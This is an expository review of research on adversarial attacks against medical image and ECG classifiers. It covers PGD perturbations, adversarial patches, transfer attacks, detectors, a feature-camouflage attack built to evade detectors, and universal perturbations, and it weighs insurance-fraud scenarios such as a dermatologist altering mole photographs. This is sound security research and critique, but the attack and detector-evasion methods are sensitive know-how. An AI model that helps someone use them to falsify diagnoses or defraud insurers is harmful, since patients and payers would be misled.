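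Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs and was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the medical images. On clean images, the AUROCs were 0.910 for retinopathy, 0.937 for pneumothorax and 0.858 for melanoma. The published models that Finlayson and colleagues were imitating had reached 0.936, 0.90 and 0.91 to 0.94, respectively, though on different test images.

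The researchers used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps, with 20 steps and ε = 0.02. For the black-box version, they trained a second ResNet-50 for each task, made adversarial examples against it, and gave those examples to the first model. The table shows how many images each target still classified correctly.

| Images | Diabetic retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
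|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

The classifiers remained highly confident under attack. Their confidence averaged 90% to 96% on clean images, 91% to 93% under the black-box attack and 100% under the white-box attack. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a human reader would have caught few of these errors.

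The transferred attacks fooled the retinal classifier on almost all of its photographs, but the melanoma classifier still got more than a third of its images right. Finlayson and colleagues give no reason for the difference. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't explain it, since the melanoma classifier was the least accurate of the three on those.

The researchers built these models as demonstrations and did little to tune them. On the project's code page, *adversarial medicine*, Finlayson asked people not to use the models for any medical purpose. He had noticed "big problems" in the public datasets and trusted the data only for proofs of concept. These problems make the models' accuracy on clean inputs a doubtful guide to clinical performance. They matter less for the white-box result, because undefended networks of every kind had already failed against attacks like PGD.

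### Adversarial patches

PGD requires making a new perturbation for each image and altering the image file. Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which require neither. A patch is a small picture that covers part of the scene. It is plainly visible, and its pixels can take any value, but the same patch works on images it was not designed for.

Brown, Mané and colleagues had introduced the method with everyday objects in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They printed a patch designed to make an image classifier output "toaster" and stuck it on a table. The classifier then labelled a photograph of the table "toaster" with 99% confidence.

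To design a patch p for a target answer ŷ, the attacker solves

maximise over p the average of log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

where A pastes the patch onto image x at location l, after a rotation and scaling t, and P is the probability that the classifier then gives to ŷ. The average covers many images, locations and rotations. In each round, the attacker pastes the current patch onto training images at random, computes the gradient with respect to the patch's own pixels and adjusts them to make ŷ more probable. A patch that exploited the details of one image, or worked only in one corner, would score badly on the average.

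A patch might also work because it hides the diseased area, or because any picture of disease would change the classifier's prediction. To test these explanations, Finlayson and colleagues made "natural" patches from real images that the classifier had assigned to the target class with the highest probability. They pasted these at random angles, at the same size as the adversarial patches.

| Patch | Diabetic retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
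|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The natural patches lowered the melanoma classifier's accuracy by 20 points and reduced its AUROC to 0.482, which is no better than guessing. But the adversarial patches did far more damage, so most of their effect must come from the calculated pattern. On melanoma, the patches made on the substitute model also transferred to the target much better than PGD examples did, probably because a patch can change its pixels by any amount.

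A patch this visible is useful only where no person looks at the picture, or where it can pass for something harmless. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an eye doctor who attaches one to his camera lens so that an insurer's software classifies every photograph as positive. He would not need to edit any files, so a check for changes made after the photograph was taken would find nothing. But they tested only patches added digitally to existing images. A patch on a lens would be badly out of focus, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work.

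### What the experiments left open

In the black-box tests, the attacker's network had the same architecture as the target and presumably started from the same ImageNet weights. Finlayson and colleagues argued that a real attacker could guess both, because nearly all successful medical classifiers at the time were fine-tuned versions of a few ImageNet networks. They also repeated their experiments with Inception and got nearly identical results, according to the project's code page. But they reported no figures for examples made on one architecture and tested on another, as would happen if an attacker guessed wrong.

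Finlayson and colleagues judged for themselves whether the perturbations were visible. Their preprint describes the PGD images as imperceptible to humans on the basis of a "qualitative" assessment, whereas the May 2018 version had called them "minimally visible". No panel of radiologists, dermatologists or eye doctors looked at the images. It remained common for researchers to make this judgment themselves. For *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), the paper's first authors compared original and altered images by eye, although they also computed a similarity score.

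### Why medicine might be unusually exposed

Most of the preprint is an argument about the American health system. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, including law scholars, developed this argument for doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019).

Finlayson and colleagues began their argument with the financial motive for attacking medical classifiers. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at $272 billion in 2011. Much of this fraud is upcoding, in which a doctor or hospital bills for a more expensive service than the one the patient received. Insurers often ask for a specific test result before they pay, so the group thought it almost inevitable that insurers would one day want a classifier to confirm a diagnosis. Anyone who secretly controlled the classifier's output could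 then determine whether the insurer paid.

Drug companies would have a similar motive if regulators let software measure the results of clinical trials. Cancer trials, for example, often use scans to measure how much tumour remains after treatment. A company could make its drug appear to work by adding a perturbation only to the scans taken after treatment. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues noted that some companies might do this to rescue a drug that had borderline results but that they believed would save lives.

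The preprint also lists technical reasons why medical classifiers might be easy targets:

- Doctors often disagree about the correct diagnosis, so an attacker who alters only doubtful images can escape notice even if an expert reviews them.
- Hospitals take medical images in standard positions and with standard exposures. A perturbation doesn't have to survive changes in angle and lighting, as it would on a road sign seen from a moving car.
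- Many medical models share a few architectures, and scientific journals and regulators expect developers to disclose which one they used.
- Hospitals are slow to replace software. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a list of diagnostic codes from 1978, although its successor had appeared in 1990.

Standard imaging also helps the defender, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged, because software can more easily spot or remove something unusual when all the images are alike. Shared architectures are a real weakness, but in their own results, how well attacks transferred varied considerably even between models with the same architecture. The *Science* article points out that researchers have found adversarial examples for essentially every type of machine-learning model, so the claim that medicine is special depends mainly on the incentives.

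In 2019 those incentives did not yet apply to images. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve anything. Insurers were using machine learning mainly on billing claims, so the *Science* article discusses billing codes more than images. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, he answered "Nowhere close!" He worried more about models that fail on new groups of patients or pick up misleading patterns in the data. He wrote about attacks because hospital and insurance executives he met were investing heavily in machine learning but had generally never heard of them.

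### The dermatologist's bill

The most detailed example concerns skin surgery. American insurers usually pay dermatologists for each procedure, which rewards unnecessary ones. A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 of them. Suppose that an insurer responds by refusing to pay for the removal of a mole unless a melanoma classifier has confirmed the diagnosis from a photograph. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected the contest to go like this:

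1. The fraudster submits photographs of other patients' moles that the classifier will call malignant.
2. The insurer starts checking, by human audit or by software, that each photograph shows the right patient.
3. The fraudster photographs the right patient's harmless mole and adds a perturbation that makes the classifier call it malignant.

They illustrated the last step with a mole from their own experiment. The classifier labeled the original image benign with more than 99% confidence and the altered version malignant with 100% confidence. A careful fraudster would choose borderline moles, because a human reviewer would see nothing strange in a "malignant" result and the classification would be easier to change.

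The dermatologist in this story takes the photograph and sends the file, so he controls the input completely. But he doesn't have the insurer's weights, and he could hardly use a query attack, because each query would be a claim for payment and such attacks needed thousands of queries per image at the time. He would have to craft the altered image on a substitute model and use it against the insurer's, and melanoma was the task on which PGD examples transferred worst. Even when the substitute had the same architecture, the target classified 37.9% of the altered images correctly. That figure includes malignant moles that the attack tried to make look benign, which would be of no use to him, and Finlayson and colleagues don't report the benign moles separately.

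A success rate of about 60% might still satisfy a fraudster. When the attack fails, the classifier correctly labels the mole harmless, and the insurer refuses payment as it would for any other patient. He runs a greater risk later, if a laboratory examines the tissue he has removed, which the perturbation doesn't affect. An insurer that also sees the laboratory reports could notice that this practice's "melanomas" nearly always turn out to be benign.

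### Submitting another patient's image

Someone who wants to deceive an insurer could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, which requires no perturbation and no knowledge of neural networks. The classifier would be right to call the photograph malignant, so the deception doesn't depend on a classification error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, argued more generally that when an attacker has an easier route to his goal that doesn't depend on such an error, research on adversarial examples may be missing the real security problem.

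Finlayson and colleagues replied that retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer's software could therefore compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones to confirm that they show the same person. It could also search all previous submissions for images that appear to come from one patient under several names. These checks would make repeated image swapping difficult, but they would not stop adversarial perturbations, because a perturbed image shows the same anatomy and still matches the right patient.

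This is a good answer where such checks exist, but the checks don't catch every substituted image. A new patient has no earlier images for comparison, and a search for duplicates finds nothing if the other patient's melanoma has never been in the database. A dermatologist who sees real melanomas every week could take an extra photograph of each one and use each extra photograph only once. The case for perturbations is stronger for a disease that needs regular imaging, such as diabetic retinopathy, because the insurer would have a series of photographs of the same eye.

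Finlayson later gave a second reply. He thought many doctors would refuse, for legal and moral reasons, to submit another patient's image, but would be comfortable with something subtler, such as rotating a picture or taking several and submitting the one most likely to get the result they wanted. The *Science* article likewise places rotation in an ethical grey zone, because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle and some angles are enough to fool a network.

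The reply works for rotated or selected pictures, but not for calculated noise. According to the *Science* article, adding such noise to fool a diagnostic model would amount to overt fraud. A doctor who objects to swapping photographs on moral grounds should therefore object to PGD as well, and a doctor without those objections would probably try the swap first. If so, the most likely manipulations are also the least technical, and many of them, such as rotation, fall outside the usual perturbation budget.

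### Attacks and workarounds

Doctors already adjust what they tell insurers, some for their patients' sake. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues cite the Endocrine Society, a professional body, which advised doctors treating obese patients to leave out the billing code for metabolic syndrome because insurers were likely to reject the combination. Doctors were to bill instead for the component diseases that the patients did have, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor who, certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller, types specially chosen phrases into the record to get past an algorithm that would otherwise refuse it.

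Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, thought that cases like these deserved much more attention. In a workaround, which he defined as the reverse of an adversarial attack, someone changes an input that a model handles wrongly so that the model produces the right output. He cited research on welfare offices in Ontario, where caseworkers learned to enter clients' details in ways that led an automated system to decisions closer to what they thought the clients needed and the law required.

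Researchers in a laboratory can tell whether altering an image caused an error or corrected one because they know the correct label for every image, but in a clinic nobody may know it. Slee used the point that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues had made about ambiguous diagnoses to argue against them. If no doctor can say for certain whether a mole is cancerous, no one can say which of the two a dermatologist did by altering its photograph. The change to the file could be identical in both cases, and only the intention would differ.

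Slee concluded that measures against attacks would also prevent workarounds. The *Science* article proposed checking that images haven't changed since capture, which would leave doctors with less room for judgement and make them more like supervised data-entry clerks. He also objected to treating the doctor as the likely attacker, which he saw as the insurer's point of view. Insurers can also benefit from wrong answers, and there were complaints that some routinely refused valid claims because they knew that many patients and doctors would not appeal. This criticism is fair to the *Science* article, which says little about manipulation by insurers, but less fair to the 2018 preprint, where one of the main examples is an insurer who alters mildly positive eye photographs to avoid paying for surgery.

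Slee's argument is more convincing for billing codes than for images. A doctor who chooses between two true codes is describing the patient, and another doctor can read that description and disagree with it. A perturbation doesn't describe the patient, and it can push a classifier towards "malignant" just as easily for a harmless mole as for a dangerous one. If the photograph stays in the patient's record, it may also mislead the next classifier that reads it. A dermatologist who is sure that the software has missed a melanoma would do better to appeal if the insurer's appeals process works, but Slee's essay is largely about what happens when it doesn't.

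## How medical images differ, and how far attacks on them transfer, 2019 to 2022

The 2018 experiments showed that medical classifiers fail under attack, just as other undefended networks did, so it was still unclear whether medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs. Finlayson and colleagues had also matched their substitute models closely to their targets, which left it unclear how well an attack would work for someone who knows little about the target. Later work suggests that an attacker with the model's weights needs only a tiny perturbation, but that attacking without them is harder than the 2018 figures suggested.

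### How small a perturbation is enough

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues rebuilt Finlayson and colleagues' three classifiers, for diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, using public images and the same architecture, ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet. They then ran white-box attacks with perturbation budgets from 0.2 to 5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale to find the smallest budget at which nearly every attack succeeds.

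A budget of one grey level was enough. The table shows accuracy at ε = 1.

| Images | Diabetic retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

PGD reduced accuracy on the X-rays to 0.6% with a perturbation budget of only 0.3, though saving an altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would remove the perturbation.

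The X-ray model became easier to attack as Ma and colleagues added diseases. Under FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 16.3% when the choice was between pneumothorax and no finding, 10.1% with masses as a third category, and 3.0% with nodules as a fourth. The extra categories also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 94.0% to 84.3%.

The two-category X-ray model was weak even on clean images, with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.937 for Finlayson and colleagues' version. Judging by the figures, Ma and colleagues seem to have computed the AUROC from the final labels instead of the probabilities. If so, the model missed about three quarters of the collapsed lungs. The retinal and skin models did better on clean images but failed just as completely under PGD.

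Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which they said typically require pixel changes of more than 8 grey levels. They took that figure from earlier experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, but the attacks in those experiments had a different goal. They had to produce one particular wrong answer out of about a thousand, whereas a medical classifier with two categories can give only one wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner had also fooled an ImageNet network by changing pixels by a single grey level. Ma and colleagues' experiments therefore establish that very small changes can fool medical classifiers, but they are weaker evidence that photographs are harder to attack.

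### Fine texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues proposed two causes. One is the fine texture of living tissue. Their saliency maps marked the pixels where a small change would affect the loss most. In some medical images, these pixels covered much of the picture, including areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attacker had more pixels to exploit. They acknowledged that texture was only a partial explanation, because many photographs also have complex textures.

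They thought the more important cause was that the networks are too big for the task. ResNet-50 became popular for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, but a medical task may have only two. To look for signs of this, they changed images along two directions, one from the network's own gradient and one from the gradients of separately trained substitutes, and plotted how the loss changed. The loss rose steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around photographs. They attributed the steep rise to oversized networks but did not train smaller ones to check.

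Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a simple five-layer network with ResNets of 8 to 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin photographs and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. All the networks did about equally well on clean images. The table shows accuracy under PGD, with ε presumably in grey levels.

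| Task | Five layers | ResNet-8 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 0.8% |
| Skin, ε = 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| OCT, ε = 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 36.1% |

The gap between the smallest and largest network is very large, but Rodriguez and colleagues chose the value of ε for each task that made the gap between the most and least robust networks widest. Size may not fully explain the gap. Among the ResNets, the one with 8 layers did best, but those with 20 and 32 layers did slightly worse than the one with 50 on skin photographs. The five-layer network has both a different design and fewer layers, and either could explain its advantage. Testing with adversarial examples from other networks would also help rule out gradient masking.

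Rodriguez and colleagues advise people who lack the resources for a proper defence to use the smallest model that performs adequately. This seems sensible, since the small network performed almost as well as larger ones on clean images. However, the advice doesn't fully apply to adversarial training, where the 50-layer network was the most robust on OCT scans.

### Recognising an altered image by its features

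In the same study, however, Ma and colleagues found that software could tell adversarial medical images from clean ones almost perfectly by looking at what happens inside the classifier.

Just before a network gives its answer, its second-last layer holds a list of numbers that summarises the image. These numbers are called deep features. Clean images of the same category tend to have similar features, so they lie close together if one thinks of each list as a point in space. One detector, kernel density, measures how crowded the space is around a new image. If the classifier puts image x in category k, and there are N training images x′ in that category, the density is

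KD(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

Here z stands for the features, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the sum shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 1 adds 0.37, while one at a distance of 3 adds about 0.0001. An image in the middle of its category therefore gets a high density, and an outlier gets a density close to zero. A simple classifier trained on clean and adversarial examples then learns where to separate the two.

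Ma and colleagues tested four detectors against four attacks. The table shows each detector's lowest AUROC across the attacks. A score of 1 means the detector ranked every adversarial image as more suspicious than every clean one.

| Detector | Diabetic retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Random forest on the features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
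| Support vector machine on rounded features | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.865 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.942 | 0.784 | 0.648 |

The last method uses an image's distances to its nearest neighbours at every layer of the network. Only the first two detectors reached the paper's headline figure of over 98%. Earlier studies had often found AUROCs below 0.8 for such detectors on everyday photographs.

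Detectors trained on examples from one attack also scored perfectly against the other three, but Ma and colleagues trained and tested them on the same underlying images, which makes the result less impressive. The main test kept training and test images separate, but it had only 107 images for melanoma.

Ma and colleagues explained the result with maps of the areas that most influenced the classifier's answer. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the important area moved from its ear to its face, still on the cat. On medical images it moved from the diseased spot to areas unrelated to the disease. The features of clean medical images were also simpler than those of photographs, so a disturbance stood out more. They suspected that an attack designed to keep the features looking normal might get past both the classifier and the detector.

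### An attack designed to evade detection

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, built one. They began by working out why ordinary attacks leave such obvious traces. Suppose a classifier has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the attacker wants answer 1. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to feature i is

(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

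where p₁ is the probability of answer 1, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights that connect the feature to the two answers. The weights stay fixed during the attack, and the factor 1 − p₁ is the same for every feature. Every step therefore pushes the features in the same direction, and after many steps they end up where clean images rarely are. The attacker can only change pixels, so the features needn't follow this direction exactly, but measurements showed that they moved in similar directions across different attacks and different steps.

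The features of medical images were also easy to change. With a perturbation budget of 1/256 of the pixel range, Yao and colleagues tried to raise the average feature value at one late layer as far as possible. It rose more than fivefold for retinal photographs, from 0.375 to 2.048, but only from about 0.19 to 0.26 for CIFAR-10 pictures. This comparison is fairer than comparing budgets across studies, since the attack and the budget were the same. But CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

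An attacker can use this freedom to disguise an altered image. Yao and colleagues modelled how the features of clean images in the target category are distributed at each layer. They then added to an ordinary attack a penalty that grows as the altered image's features move away from the nearest cluster of clean ones. The combined attack pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer while making the image's features typical of that answer at every layer. The attacker needs the model's weights and some clean images from the target category.

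They tested this adaptive attack against six detectors, using retinal photographs and chest X-rays of people with and without pneumonia. Against an ordinary attack, iterated FGSM, five of the detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.99. Against the adaptive attack, their AUROCs fell to between 0.06 and 0.78 on retinal photographs and between 0 and 0.73 on X-rays. The classifier still gave the wrong answer for 99.5% of the retinal photographs and 90.9% of the X-rays. Four earlier adaptive attacks each left at least one of these five detectors with an AUROC above 0.9 on retinal photographs.

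A detector with an AUROC near 0 ranked the altered images as more normal than the clean ones, so a defender who expected this attack could flag images that look too normal. The attacker could then respond by aiming for ordinary features instead of ideal ones.

Yao and colleagues also tried the attack knowing only the target's architecture. With a budget four times as large, hiding the features still defeated most of the detectors, but fewer images fooled the target networks. The share that did fell from 83.2% to 68.2% for ResNet-50 and from 88.6% to 73.2% for VGG-16, another common network. A later paper, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), also applied the method to three-dimensional scans.

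### What a detector is still good for

Research on detectors continued with ordinary attacks. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compared five detectors for classifiers trained to recognise cancer on chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Two were complete image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, which learned directly from clean and adversarial images. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features from a DenseNet.

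A PGD attack with ε = 0.004, about one grey level if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. In each case, accuracy under attack is close to the classifier's error rate on clean images, so the attack probably flipped nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

| Detector | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
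|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The table shows how often three of the detectors correctly sorted a mixture of clean and PGD images at that budget. Joel and colleagues found that detection got worse as the perturbations got smaller, and that training a detector on very small perturbations helped only until the difference from clean images became too slight to learn. Smaller perturbations also did less harm to the classifier, so the attacks the detectors missed were usually weak.

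The claim that medical attacks are easy to detect holds for unmodified standard attacks, but not for an attacker who has the weights and expects a detector. All the attacks in this comparison were white-box attacks on the classifier, and none also tried to fool the detector, even though Yao and colleagues had already shown how much difference this could make.

A hospital would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose it takes 100,000 scans a year, of which ten are adversarial, and the detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the clean ones. Staff would have to look into about 1,000 false alarms to find ten real attacks. Where attacks are this rare, people could learn to ignore even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99.

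### Electrocardiograms and the clinicians' test

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, asked clinicians whether the perturbations were visible. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a line that rises and falls with each beat, and some watches can now record one from a single pair of contacts. Doctors can't read millions of these recordings, so software has to analyze many of them.

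Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition for recognising heart rhythms. The competition data contained 8,528 recordings, lasting 9 to about 60 seconds, in four categories: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms, and noise. The network classified 88% of the test recordings correctly.

Ordinary PGD fooled the network but produced heart tracings that looked wrong. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it tends to push one point on the line up and the next one down by the same fixed amount. Such changes look like faint speckle in a photograph, but on a smooth line they look like tiny square steps, which a heart doesn't produce.

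The remedy was to smooth the perturbation by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Smoothing a finished perturbation could spoil its effect, so Han and colleagues made smoothing part of the attack:

x_adv = x + (1/m) Σ θ ∗ Kᵢ

Here x is the original recording, θ is a list of adjustable numbers, and ∗ Kᵢ means smoothing with the i-th of m = 5 bell-shaped weightings, ranging from narrow to wide. PGD adjusts θ to raise the network's loss after this smoothing, so it searches only for perturbations that work when smooth.

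This attack changed the network's answer for 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack aimed for the answer "normal", the mistake most likely to leave a patient untreated. For the other categories, any wrong answer counted as a success.

Two specialists, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical system, then took part in two tests. In the first, they judged whether the original and altered recordings in each of 250 pairs belonged to the same category. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, so the alterations hardly ever changed the diagnosis a person would make.

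In the second test, the two participants had to pick out the altered recording from each pair. They were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. Han and colleagues describe the smooth examples as indistinguishable from the originals, which is a slight overstatement. Two people judging 100 pairs each would rarely get 62% right by luck, so they must have noticed some difference. But a doctor in a clinic would not have the original for comparison, as they did.

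*ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar test with three cardiologists, who classified 48 shuffled recordings, some original and some altered. They gave every altered recording the same label as its original. They judged the rhythm by the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. They also thought the small irregularities might be noise from the instrument. Doctors may therefore accept a visible perturbation if it looks like a fault they see every day.

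Han and colleagues also tested whether these examples were rare. They made 1,000 new versions of one altered recording by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. The same treatment produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings that the attack had altered successfully. This is evidence against the 2013 idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, isolated pockets, at least for this network. The smooth attack has since become a test for defences. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, used it on both single-channel recordings and hospital-style recordings with 12 channels.

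### When the substitute doesn't match the target

All these attacks depended mainly on having the model's weights. An attacker without them would usually have to rely on transfer from a substitute model. Transfer was easier in the 2018 black-box tests because the substitutes had the same architecture, training data and ImageNet starting weights as their targets.

Bortsova and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, removed these advantages one at a time. They used three large public collections:

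- 88,702 retinal photographs, for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer
- 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled for 14 conditions
- 327,680 small pieces of microscope images of lymph nodes, for breast cancer that has spread.

For each task, they trained versions of two architectures, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, starting some from ImageNet weights (pre-training) and others from random weights. They also split the training patients into two halves, so that a substitute could be trained on the same patients as the target or on entirely different ones.

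To set the budget, they tried ε from 0.01 to 0.06, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, and compared the altered images with the originals by eye. They chose 0.02, about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, where the changes were still subtle, though already faintly visible on X-rays. As a control, they shuffled the values of each perturbation to random positions in the image. At this budget the shuffled versions hardly affected the AUROC, so nearly all the damage came from the calculated pattern.

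The first table shows the AUROC of a pre-trained target model, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks and over both architectures. The target and substitute models were trained on data from the same patients.

| Substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
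| Not pre-trained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Not pre-trained, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

In the matched case, the attack on the retinal model succeeded completely, much as it had for Finlayson and colleagues. When the attacker used a substitute with random starting weights, the retinal model kept an AUROC of 0.80, even though the substitute had the same architecture and training data. For retinal photographs, shared ImageNet pretraining mattered more than a shared architecture.

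A likely reason is that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, which leaves their decision boundaries closer together. Bortsova and colleagues found that the effect was strongest where pre-training helped most. Pre-training raised clean AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94 on retinal photographs and from 0.75 to 0.78 on X-rays. On lymph node images, where it gave no benefit, attacks instead transferred better between two randomly initialized networks. This might also explain why Finlayson and colleagues' attack transferred much better on retinal photographs than on X-rays, a difference they had left unexplained.

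The second table shows what happened when the substitute learned from different patients. None of these networks had pre-training.

| Substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same patients | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half as many different patients | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
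| Different architecture, same patients | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as many different patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Both halves came from the same collection, so the images were of the same kind and only the patients differed. This difference alone weakened the attack in all three tasks. A real outside attacker's images would probably also come from other hospitals and machines, which might weaken the attack further.

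These results are consistent with the 2018 figures but narrow the conditions under which they apply. We can expect an AUROC near zero when the developer and the attacker both build their models from public data and ImageNet weights. If the developer has private data or the attacker guesses wrong about the starting weights, many attacks fail. A fraudster who can't query the model has no simple way to find out which case he is in.

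Keeping training data private does not fully protect a model either. Bortsova and colleagues trained some target models on only a tenth of the images and attacked them using substitute models trained on a larger group of other patients. When both models were pre-trained on ImageNet, the attack reduced the retinal model's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13 if the substitute had the same architecture and to 0.45 if it had a different one. Without pre-training, these targets were barely affected, but they were of little use on retinal photographs even before the attack, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

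The paper by Bortsova and colleagues also qualifies the finding by Ma and colleagues that medical classifiers are easy to attack. Ma and colleagues studied attackers who had the model's weights. In the transfer tests, perturbations tended to become visible before they became highly effective. Bortsova and colleagues suggested that a blinded study with medical experts would be the best way to judge visibility, but they did not run one.

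They recommend that developers of sensitive systems avoid popular architectures, ImageNet weights and public data where they can, and publish less about how they built the model. This would make it harder for an attacker to train a good substitute model, but it conflicts with the openness that journals and regulators expect. It can also reduce accuracy, as the drop from 0.94 to 0.86 on retinal photographs shows. They propose it only as an addition to proper defences, and only when the loss of performance is small.

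### One perturbation for every patient

The attacks described so far need a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to. The attacker computes it once, and adding it to an image then takes no more work than applying a filter.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such patterns on skin photographs in seven categories, OCT scans in four, and chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Their method works like this:

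1. Start with a blank pattern.
2. Pick a training image at random and add the current pattern to it.
3. Use FGSM to compute a small change that pushes this image towards a wrong answer, and add that change to the pattern.
4. If the pattern has become too large, bring it back to the permitted size.
5. Continue with the other images, for up to 15 rounds.

Changes that help with only one image tend to cancel out, while those that help with many build up. The attacker needs the model's gradients to compute the pattern, but not to apply it to new patients' images.

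The table gives the fooling rate, the share of test images for which the pattern changes the model's answer. The budgets are in grey levels out of 255.

| Images | Budget | Inception v3 | Random pattern, Inception v3 | Range over seven architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 9.5 | 90.0% | 11.8% | 82.9% to 90.3% |
| OCT | 15.2 | 73.9% | 3.4% | 72.3% to 74.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 10.1 | 79.8% | 3.0% | 49.3% to 79.8% |

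The seven architectures were about equally vulnerable, except that two older ones, VGG16 and VGG19, had fooling rates of only about 50% on X-rays. But under attack these two models gave nearly every patient the same answer, which makes a classifier useless. Because half of the test patients had pneumonia, giving everyone the same answer results in a fooling rate of about 50%.

The patterns had a similar effect in the other tasks. With one type of pattern, Inception v3 put most skin photographs into two of the seven categories and most OCT scans into one of the four. Hirano and colleagues also made targeted patterns, which got models to give a chosen answer with success rates above 80% and would be far more useful to an insurance fraudster than patterns that cause random errors.

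Universal perturbations have to be larger than individual ones. The budgets here are about ten grey levels, whereas Ma and colleagues needed only one. Bortsova and colleagues could faintly see changes of about 2.5 grey levels on X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with Hirano and colleagues' description of their patterns as almost imperceptible. The two groups used different patterns and image sizes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a radiologist might well notice a change of ten levels. Software could also look for the pattern if it appeared on every scan.

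### Computing the pattern from everyday photographs

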